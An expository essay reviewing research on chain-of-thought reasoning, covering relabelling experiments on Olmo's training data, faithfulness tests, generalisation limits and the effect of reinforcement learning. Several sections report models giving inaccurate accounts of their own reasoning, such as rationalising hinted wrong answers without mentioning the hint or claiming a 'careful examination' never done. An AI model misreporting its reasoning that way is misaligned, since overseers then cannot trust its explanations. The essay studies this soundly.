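Olmo's mid-training data suggests why "Okay" works. Mid-training is a late stage of next-token training on a smaller, selected mix of data, and Olmo's included about 149,000 reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". To test whether the model had learned the connection there, Sophie Wang and colleagues went back to the version of Olmo from the end of pretraining. They put it through mid-training three times, on different versions of the same 10 billion tokens:

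- The *original* data had no changes.
- In the *renamed* data, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere.
- The *redirected* data had the same replacement, and "Okay," also replaced the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers.

All three runs used the same settings and document order. The table gives scores on MATH-500 when the reply began with a blank line and the word shown.

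| Opening word | Original data | Renamed data | Redirected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

One problem was to factor the expression *ab* + 5*b* + 2*a* + 10. When the reply began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on the renamed data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and reached the right answer. It still wrote about chickens as birds in ordinary sentences.

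Scores were low because the runs used only a tenth of the usual mid-training data. When the researchers repeated the renaming with all 100 billion tokens, the "Chicken" opening scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for a model trained on unedited data.

After the researchers removed "Okay" from the mid-training data, the model almost stopped producing the word. Its probability after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied "Okay", the model still went on to reason. It had probably learned the connection earlier, since "Okay" was already raising accuracy at the end of pretraining. Redirecting the word so that it led to a new question disrupted the reasoning much more than removing it did. A reply that began with "Okay" then continued with a question such as what the first step is in solving 2*x* + 3 = 5*x* − 4, and hardly ever solved the original problem.

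"Hmm" complicates this explanation because it worked about as well as "Okay", even though only 13 of the traces began with it. After pretraining alone, the model continued "Hmm" with "I'm not sure what", so it had probably already learned that the word introduces someone thinking aloud. Mid-training could then have taught the model to continue any such opening with a full solution.

The renaming edits also raised accuracy when replies had no fixed opening, from 13.8% to 23.3%, perhaps because the model began more of its replies with a solution. This 9.5-point rise is far too small to account for the 35-point gain for "Chicken".

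The researchers found the same pattern in SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face, where reasoning traces made up 0.55% of the 2 billion training tokens. They changed only about 1,500 words, nearly all at the start of a trace, and accuracy with "Chicken" rose from 1.1% to 11.7%. In a second test, where traces made up 10% of the data, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 25.8%.

### "Think duck duck goose"

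The same kind of edit can change the effect of an instruction. Sophie Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game, throughout the 10 billion tokens. They then tested the retrained Olmo with each phrase in the prompt, without specifying how the reply should start.

| Instruction and test | Original data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step", MATH-500 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
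| "Think duck duck goose", MATH-500 | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| "Think step by step", GSM8K | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| "Think duck duck goose", GSM8K | 4.2% | 18.8% |

After the edit, the nonsense phrase worked at least as well as the real instruction. This supports the idea that "Let's think step by step" works partly because of the texts in which such phrases appear, and that a model may not need to understand it as a description of how to think. The result is less striking than the one for "Chicken", because the scores are low and the real instruction's score also improved.

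### Who wrote the traces

These experiments show that a base model can pick up the habit of reasoning from particular texts in its training data. But those texts were reasoning traces from other language models, including Google's Gemini and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, rather than human writing. So Olmo had learned to imitate the output of reasoning models before it had any reinforcement learning of its own.

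Its replies resembled that output. Phrases about checking, such as "let me double-check", appeared in 97% of the replies that began with "Okay" but only 5% of those that began with "To". The "To" replies were more like textbook solutions, with sentences like "First, we need to find", and were about a quarter as long. They scored 56.7%, compared with 76.9% for the "Okay" replies in the same test and 41.5% for replies with no fixed opening. So the model had also learned a plainer way of setting out solutions, but people may not have written the text it learned this from.

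The same problem affects any recent base model whose training data may include reasoning traces. If such a model writes long solutions and checks its work, that is poor evidence of what models can learn from human writing alone. Cohere's pretraining data is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much this problem affects the results of Ruis and colleagues.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is a useful comparison because Meta released it before o1. None of the openings that Sophie Wang and colleagues tried raised its accuracy much above zero. Perhaps its training data contained too few traces beginning with "Okay". But the software could find no answer in 94% of its replies, so the model may just have handled the prompt badly. When the prompt included worked examples, the model solved 18.7% of the problems, and beginning with "Okay" lowered that to 15.3%.

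Part of the effect in Olmo might still come from human writing, since "Okay" helped before the model was trained on the traces in mid-training. At that stage, the model typically followed "Okay" with "so I'm not sure", which sounds more like someone on a forum than a reasoning model. However, Olmo 3 dates from 2025, and web pages collected by then could include plenty of chatbot text.

Older models are better evidence of what models learned from human writing. According to Fu and colleagues, about 60% of GPT-3's training text came from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, and most of the rest came from other web pages and books. No language model of that period could write a useful solution to a maths problem, so any useful solutions GPT-3 learned from must have been written by people or simpler software. Minerva comes closest to an experiment on such text, because its extra training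 used mathematical web pages and papers from 2022 or earlier. But Minerva was tested with worked examples in its prompts, so its results can't show whether the extra training made it more likely to write steps unprompted.

Researchers can also rule out model-written text by generating the training data with fixed algorithms, as Nye and colleagues did for long addition. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) applies this to pretraining and reports that particular kinds of algorithmic data improve particular reasoning skills. But such data also excludes human explanations, so it can't show what a model learns from them. A direct test would remove or relabel the worked solutions in web text from before 2020, then compare a model trained on the edited text with one trained on the original.

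## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that has learned what worked solutions look like might write steps only because solutions contain them, and reach its answer in some other way. This can't be true in every case, because LaMDA's gains on GSM8K disappeared when it wrote the steps after the answer. But an average gain doesn't show whether the steps produced the answer to any particular question.

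There are three separate questions about a trace: whether the answer depends on it, whether it gives the model's real reasons, and whether the skill extends beyond familiar problems. Suppose a user asks for 27 × 14 and adds that the answer is probably 388. The model writes that 27 × 4 is 118, adds 270 and gets 388. Its answer depends on the steps, because 270 + 118 is 388. But the steps don't show that the user's remark led the model to write 118 instead of 108.

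### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports the considerations that determined the answer. They have no independent record of those considerations, so they usually change the trace or the prompt and see what happens to the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the trace. They used a model with 175 billion parameters that Anthropic had tuned with human feedback to act as an assistant. It wrote 100 traces, averaging four sentences, for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The researchers then altered the traces in four ways:

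- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what was left.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the start of the trace without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

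The table gives the results of the first two tests. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut off the written steps or added a mistake.

| Test | Trace cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
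| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written steps changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. The science figure was low because the model could already answer most of those questions without the steps. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so they must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

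Rewording the written steps hardly affected accuracy, so the model's choice of words probably didn't carry hidden information that helped it answer. Dots in place of the steps didn't raise accuracy, which was also true of LaMDA.

Larger models relied less on their written steps. On seven of the eight tests, writing steps changed the 13-billion-parameter version's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter version's. The same pattern appeared with sums of two to sixteen numbers, and models also relied more on their steps when the sums were harder. Both results make sense if a model relies on steps mainly when it can't solve the problem without them.

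An unchanged answer is weak evidence that a trace is misleading. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that a helpful model should arguably ignore a mistake planted in its reasoning if it knows the right answer. Under the mistake test, its unchanged answer would still count as evidence that the trace is misleading. Lanham and colleagues suggest that base models might follow their own steps more closely than the assistant model they tested did, because base models are trained only to continue text plausibly.

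### Answers the model has before it starts

Cox and colleagues recorded the internal numbers of five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, just before each model wrote its first step. They used a simple statistical test called a probe to predict from these numbers the yes-or-no answer the model would give after the steps. They scored the probe by the chance that it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for the largest model in each of the two families.

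| Task | Gemma 2 9B, direct / with steps | Probe | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct / with steps | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% / 87.8% | 0.999 | 75.2% / 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0.996 | 87.0% / 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Plausible sentences about sport | 77.8% / 89.0% | 0.956 | 79.6% / 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% / 89.6% | 0.878 | 78.4% / 88.6% | 0.778 |

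The probe did worst on logical deduction, where steps generally helped most. On the anachronism and social questions, it could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance. Steps still raised Qwen's accuracy on anachronisms by 12 points, even though the probe could predict its final answers. Perhaps Qwen already had the answer, but the prompt for a direct answer failed to draw it out.

The researchers also replaced the trace with an ellipsis for questions the model had answered correctly. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The models didn't need a trace to answer questions about anachronisms, but more than half of each model's answers to them changed when the researchers supplied a trace that argued for the wrong answer.

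Cox and colleagues could also push a model towards "yes" or "no" by shifting its internal numbers as it wrote. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer they had pushed it towards. This shows that a model can make up a premise to fit a conclusion. But they applied the push throughout the trace, so the experiment doesn't show that an early decision leads a model to make up premises in ordinary use.

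A model can write steps to fit an answer only if it already has the answer. On a long enough version of the cup problem, it can't have the answer before it writes the steps. Steps that a model needs are therefore much harder to fake than steps it could have left out. Most tests in which the steps seem to have no effect on the answer use questions that the model can answer without them.

Giving the steps to a different model also tests whether they contain anything useful. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had stronger reasoning models write traces for AIME problems, then showed weaker reasoning models the first part of each trace. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could carry on reasoning, 88% came before the trace stated the answer. The weaker models could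 solve 16% to 46% of the problems alone, so the traces don't account for all of these early successes. Still, accuracy generally rose as the weaker models saw more of a trace, so the unfinished reasoning contained something they could use.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more sceptical. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), he compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In 2025 his group replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. That result can't hold for traces in general, because on AQuA a single wrong percentage often changed the answer.

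### Influences that the trace leaves out

Even when an answer depends on the steps, something the model doesn't mention may have shaped the steps. Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the prompt contained several solved multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) for a new question when it was wrong, and wrote out reasons for choosing it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written steps never mentioned the pattern.

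Turpin also worked on a larger follow-up, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). One of its prompts shows a question with a wrong answer marked, along with a note that this answer may not be correct, and then asks the question again. In one example, the question is what is most likely to strengthen economic growth. The right answer is (D), investment tax credits, but the prompt marks (C), a falling stock of capital goods.

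GPT-3.5 chose (C), with the explanation that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. In another reply, it wrote that a falling stock can indicate a decline in investment and that tax credits can lead to growth, but still chose (C). A reader could easily spot the contradiction in that second reply. The first reply is a coherent argument for a wrong answer, with no sign of where the answer came from.

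The table shows how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed towards it, and how often its written steps mentioned that influence.

| What the prompt contained | Increase, in points | Influence mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A user suggesting the wrong answer | 23 | 4% |
| An example with the wrong answer marked | 36 | Never |
| A black square beside right answers in the examples, and beside a wrong option in the question | 52 | Never |
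| An argument for the wrong answer | 67 | 4% |

Imitation of human writing could explain why models don't mention this influence on their answers. People who write out solutions explain the problem and rarely add that they picked (A) because the last few answers were (A), so a model that learned from such text would have few such admissions to imitate.

A model's explanation of its arithmetic may also differ from how it computed the answer. Barez and colleagues describe research by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60" with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

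These tests show that traces leave out real causes, but they don't show that the steps had no effect on the answer. The marked answer may have led GPT-3.5 to write a bad argument, which then led it to choose (C). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its test takes traces that failed for not mentioning a hint, replaces them with three dots, and counts a trace as faithful if the answer changes. This is a fair measure of whether the answer depends on the trace, but someone who read the argument about capital goods would still be wrong about why the model made it.

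Supervised training can reduce the problem. Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer questions with no hint, then trained it to give the same reasoning when a user suggested an answer. The effect of such suggestions fell from 23 points to 3. The average effect of eight other influences, which were not in the training data, fell from 43 points to 27.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Few users would write a prompt in which every answer is (A), so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in pairs of plain questions. One pair compares the locations of the Ajay River, in India, and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly said no. When they asked whether the salt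 flat is south of the river, it often said no again, arguing that places on different continents can't be meaningfully compared this way. It gave that wrong answer 126 times out of 200.

The researchers asked each question in 4,834 such pairs ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the direction it leaned. These are the rates for some models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode off.

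| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 0.45% |

The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The base model's result matters most for the imitation account because it shows that a model can make this kind of error before developers train it to please users.

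The rates are low, though they were higher (3.2% to 19.6%) in an earlier version of the study, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. Changing the order of a question might also change which facts the model recalls, in which case its reasoning would be faithful but start from different facts. In the typical model, about half of the pairs classed as unfaithful involved changed facts and no change of argument. In another 18%, the model stated consistent facts but switched arguments, which differences in recall can't explain.

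Arcuschin and colleagues also found unjustified steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, *n* = 1. The solution is written like a proof but doesn't include that examination. In all three pairs of models tested, the non-reasoning model took unjustified steps in correct solutions more often than the reasoning model.

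### Taller stacks of blocks

A model could follow its own steps and report them accurately, yet solve only the kinds of problems it had seen. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solution is to start with the block that belongs at the bottom and add the others one at a time.

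They wrote worked examples with few blocks, at several levels of generality, and tested the models on stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. The table gives accuracy on 261 of the simple stacking problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that check each move, for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
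| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of stacking from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller, although the method is the same for any height. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns in the examples and did not learn a general procedure. They also wrote that only the narrowest prompt kept most of the improvement, but in their own figures, the prompt with a method for any Blocksworld problem did nearly as well with GPT-4 and better with Claude 3 Opus.

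They extended three other tasks in the same way. Given examples with at most a few coin flips, GPT-4 Turbo stayed above 90% accuracy until the problems reached 31 steps. Its accuracy dropped much sooner with last letters and bracketed arithmetic. In the letter task, its long answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

One possible cause is that small errors add up. To test this, the researchers gave five models all 118 sums with one-digit numbers and a one-digit result, and every model got them all right. They took this as evidence that the models hadn't learned the procedure. But a step in a long expression also involves finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else correctly. The 118 sums don't test those skills, so errors of that kind could still add up.

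The results show that GPT-4 and similar models couldn't reliably extend a simple method from a few examples, though the models may still have learned something beyond those examples. Stechly and colleagues invented a task in which the model takes letter 1 from word 1, letter 2 from word 2, and so on. Worked examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on it from 1.8% to 26%.

### Training on letter puzzles alone

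No one outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 saw in training, so outsiders can't easily tell which problems were new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on puzzles built from two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each training example applied two operations in a row and wrote out the intermediate result.

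The models were perfect on the combinations they had seen in training. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they got 0.01% of the examples of the fourth pair completely right.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except move, move | Move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only one mixed order | The other mixed order | 0% | 100% |

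In the first two rows, the model wrote a correct intermediate result and then applied the wrong operation to it. In the last row, the order of the operations doesn't affect the answer. Shifting APPLE and then moving a letter gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, while moving the letter first gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. A model that used the order from its training therefore got the right answer by the wrong steps.

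The models handled changes in length and format just as poorly. After training on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Inserting a meaningless token into the question also led to errors. But the models quickly learned the missing operations once examples of them made up about 0.015% of the data.

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem:

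$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the model's expected error on new problems, and *R̂* is its error on the *n* training examples. *B* is the largest possible error on one problem, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training ones, on a scale of 0 to 1. The bound is an upper limit on error, so it doesn't show that a model must do badly on unfamiliar problems. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right side is at least *B*, and no model's expected error can exceed *B* anyway. Δ is 1 for a combination that never appears in training, so the theorem can't explain the failures in the table.

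In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that the main model has only about 600,000 parameters. He also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or reconsider. The size objection is weaker against the current version of the study, which found similar behavior in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after further training on the puzzles.

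The narrow training data is a bigger problem than size. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn the operations as separate parts it can recombine. Web text contains thousands of procedures in many combinations and at many lengths. Even models trained on narrow data don't always fail this way. Nye and colleagues' larger scratchpad models did better on sums longer than any in their training. The letter puzzles show that writing steps doesn't by itself make a model general, but they don't show how general a model trained on human writing becomes.

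### Imitating a procedure and carrying it out

*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (Shao and Cheng, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" restricts the model to text that resembles reasoning in its training data. Each step then becomes part of the context for the next step and for the answer. Shao and Cheng contrast this with "true reasoning", which they define by five abilities, including working with abstract symbols, understanding cause and effect, and applying principles to problems with a new structure. They write that a model might add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying it has seen, but would probably fail in a radically unfamiliar number system.

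Shao and Cheng's description of how prompts work is sound, and is essentially the imitation account, but it doesn't follow that this isn't reasoning. Any model that generates text one token at a time works this way, whether it reasons well or badly. Shao and Cheng report no experiments and label their table comparing a true reasoner with a language model as hypothetical.

Their addition example also points to a difficulty, because perfectly imitating a fixed procedure like addition is the same as performing it. A child who learns to carry is imitating a teacher, but if the child gets the right digit and the right carry in every column, for numbers that never came up in class, the child has added the numbers. The same is true of a model that writes each step correctly and uses it in the next.

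Imitation can still have important flaws. With its "careful examination," Claude copied the wording of a proof without doing the work, and the models in Zhao and colleagues' study wrote a correct step and then didn't use it properly. In both cases the researchers could identify the fault without defining true reasoning, by checking whether each step was sound and whether the next one followed from it.

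Only one part of Shao and Cheng's argument holds up, the prediction that a model limited to imitation will do worse as problems become less like its training text. The results on Blocksworld and the letter puzzles support this prediction for the models tested. This limitation doesn't apply to written reasoning in general, because in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics. But that model had also learned from the results of its own attempts, so its success doesn't show how far a model can get by imitating human solutions alone.

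## What reinforcement learning added to imitated reasoning

To find out how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation, researchers compare reasoning models with the base models from which they were trained. If a base model had already learned the reasoning by imitation, it should sometimes solve the same problems by the same methods, and reinforcement learning should mainly make it do so more often.

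### Training a model on its own solutions

In *STaR*, published two years before o1, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning it had written itself. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they gave the model ten questions with written reasoning and had it answer the 9,741 training questions in the same way. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the next set. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

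A model learns nothing this way from problems it never solves. For those problems, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed from the prompt.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, direct answer | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with steps | 36.6% | 3.1% |
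| Trained on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model 30 times its size that had been trained to answer directly. The training still required a model that could already solve enough problems to get started, and GPT-2 could not, even in arithmetic. The filter also let through some bad reasoning, because a model can guess one in five CommonsenseQA questions correctly and then train on the reasoning that came with the guess.

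The equations for the two kinds of training are closely related. Supervised learning on a human solution *z*\* with answer *y*\* moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(*z*\*, *y*\* | *x*), which makes that solution more probable. Reinforcement learning moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(z, y \mid x)\big]$$

where the model samples the trace *z* and answer *y* itself, and *R* is the reward. If *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong replies drop out of the average. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe their method as an approximation to reinforcement learning.

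GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, also makes wrong replies less likely. It samples a group of replies to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. Suppose a model attempts 27 × 14 eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each right reply gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. GRPO then rescales these weights. If all eight replies are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

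Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model has already written, so unlike training on a textbook, it can't directly introduce a method the model would never have tried. But training changes what the model writes next, and over many rounds small changes might add up to something the base model would practically never produce.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers often look for such changes with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

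$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. In 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving each one at least once. If reinforcement learning raises the single-attempt chance to 90% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other, the average rises from 2% to 45%. However, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

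Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They took base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better when the models had one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

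A model given hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read traces for the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The base model had written at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. In one of their training runs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

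Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they calculated the probability of the trained model's replies under the base model, and these were about as probable as the base model's own more probable replies. But they did this for only two AIME problems, too few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

Supervised training on another model's traces, known as distillation, widened the range of problems a model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning narrowed it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. DeepSeek-R1, however, was a much stronger model that had itself been through reinforcement learning.

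### Habits that came before the training

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to reflect on its work during reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this behavior was new by giving 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 685-billion-parameter model that R1-Zero started from. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and proposed to verify its work, and in one reply it broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

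R1-Zero's replies included reflection more often, but the replies that did weren't necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also traced part of the growth in trace length to a flaw in GRPO, which divides each reply's weight by its length, so a long wrong reply gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Longer traces alone are therefore not good evidence of better reasoning.

The same study found that the Qwen2.5 base models answered questions like a chat model even when the prompt contained only the question. This is a reason for caution, because much of the evidence in this debate comes from these models. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math had included chat-style questions and answers in its pretraining, so it may already have had something close to instruction tuning. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, might also have learned some of its phrases from other models' output.

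The prompt can also make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five tests when given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt format that DeepSeek had used. If training begins with an unsuitable format, much of it may only recover an ability the model already had.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier habits affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. The models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with low scores, but after identical training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

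Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check results, abandon failing approaches, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. The researchers then trained Llama on a small set of solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Solutions with the same habits but wrong answers worked equally well, but with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. The habits evidently mattered more than correct examples or extra tokens.

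They also tried to teach Llama the habits through ordinary text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, checking and backtracking were rare. They selected pages that contained the habits and others that mostly lacked them, and had a Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if it had first been trained on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten pages with the habits, but improved little if it had been trained on the other set.

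This supports the imitation account fairly directly, because the habits came from text and determined how useful the later training was. It is weaker evidence about human writing, because a language model had rewritten the pages. The result also comes from one game and two 3-billion-parameter models, but it shows why two base models with similar scores can respond so differently to the same training.

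### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to get a base model to reason well without changing its weights. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, based on patterns in the reasoning model's internal numbers. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers. Adding it to the base model's internal numbers makes that model more likely to write that kind of sentence.

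The base model then wrote the solutions. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, software used the reasoning model to decide which kind of step was needed and added the matching vector. The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The table gives some of their results on MATH-500. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models.

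| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Supervised learning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
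| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone and 11% for the four distilled models. It affected only about 5–12% of tokens in the first group. With random vectors instead, the base model did worse than with no steering. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

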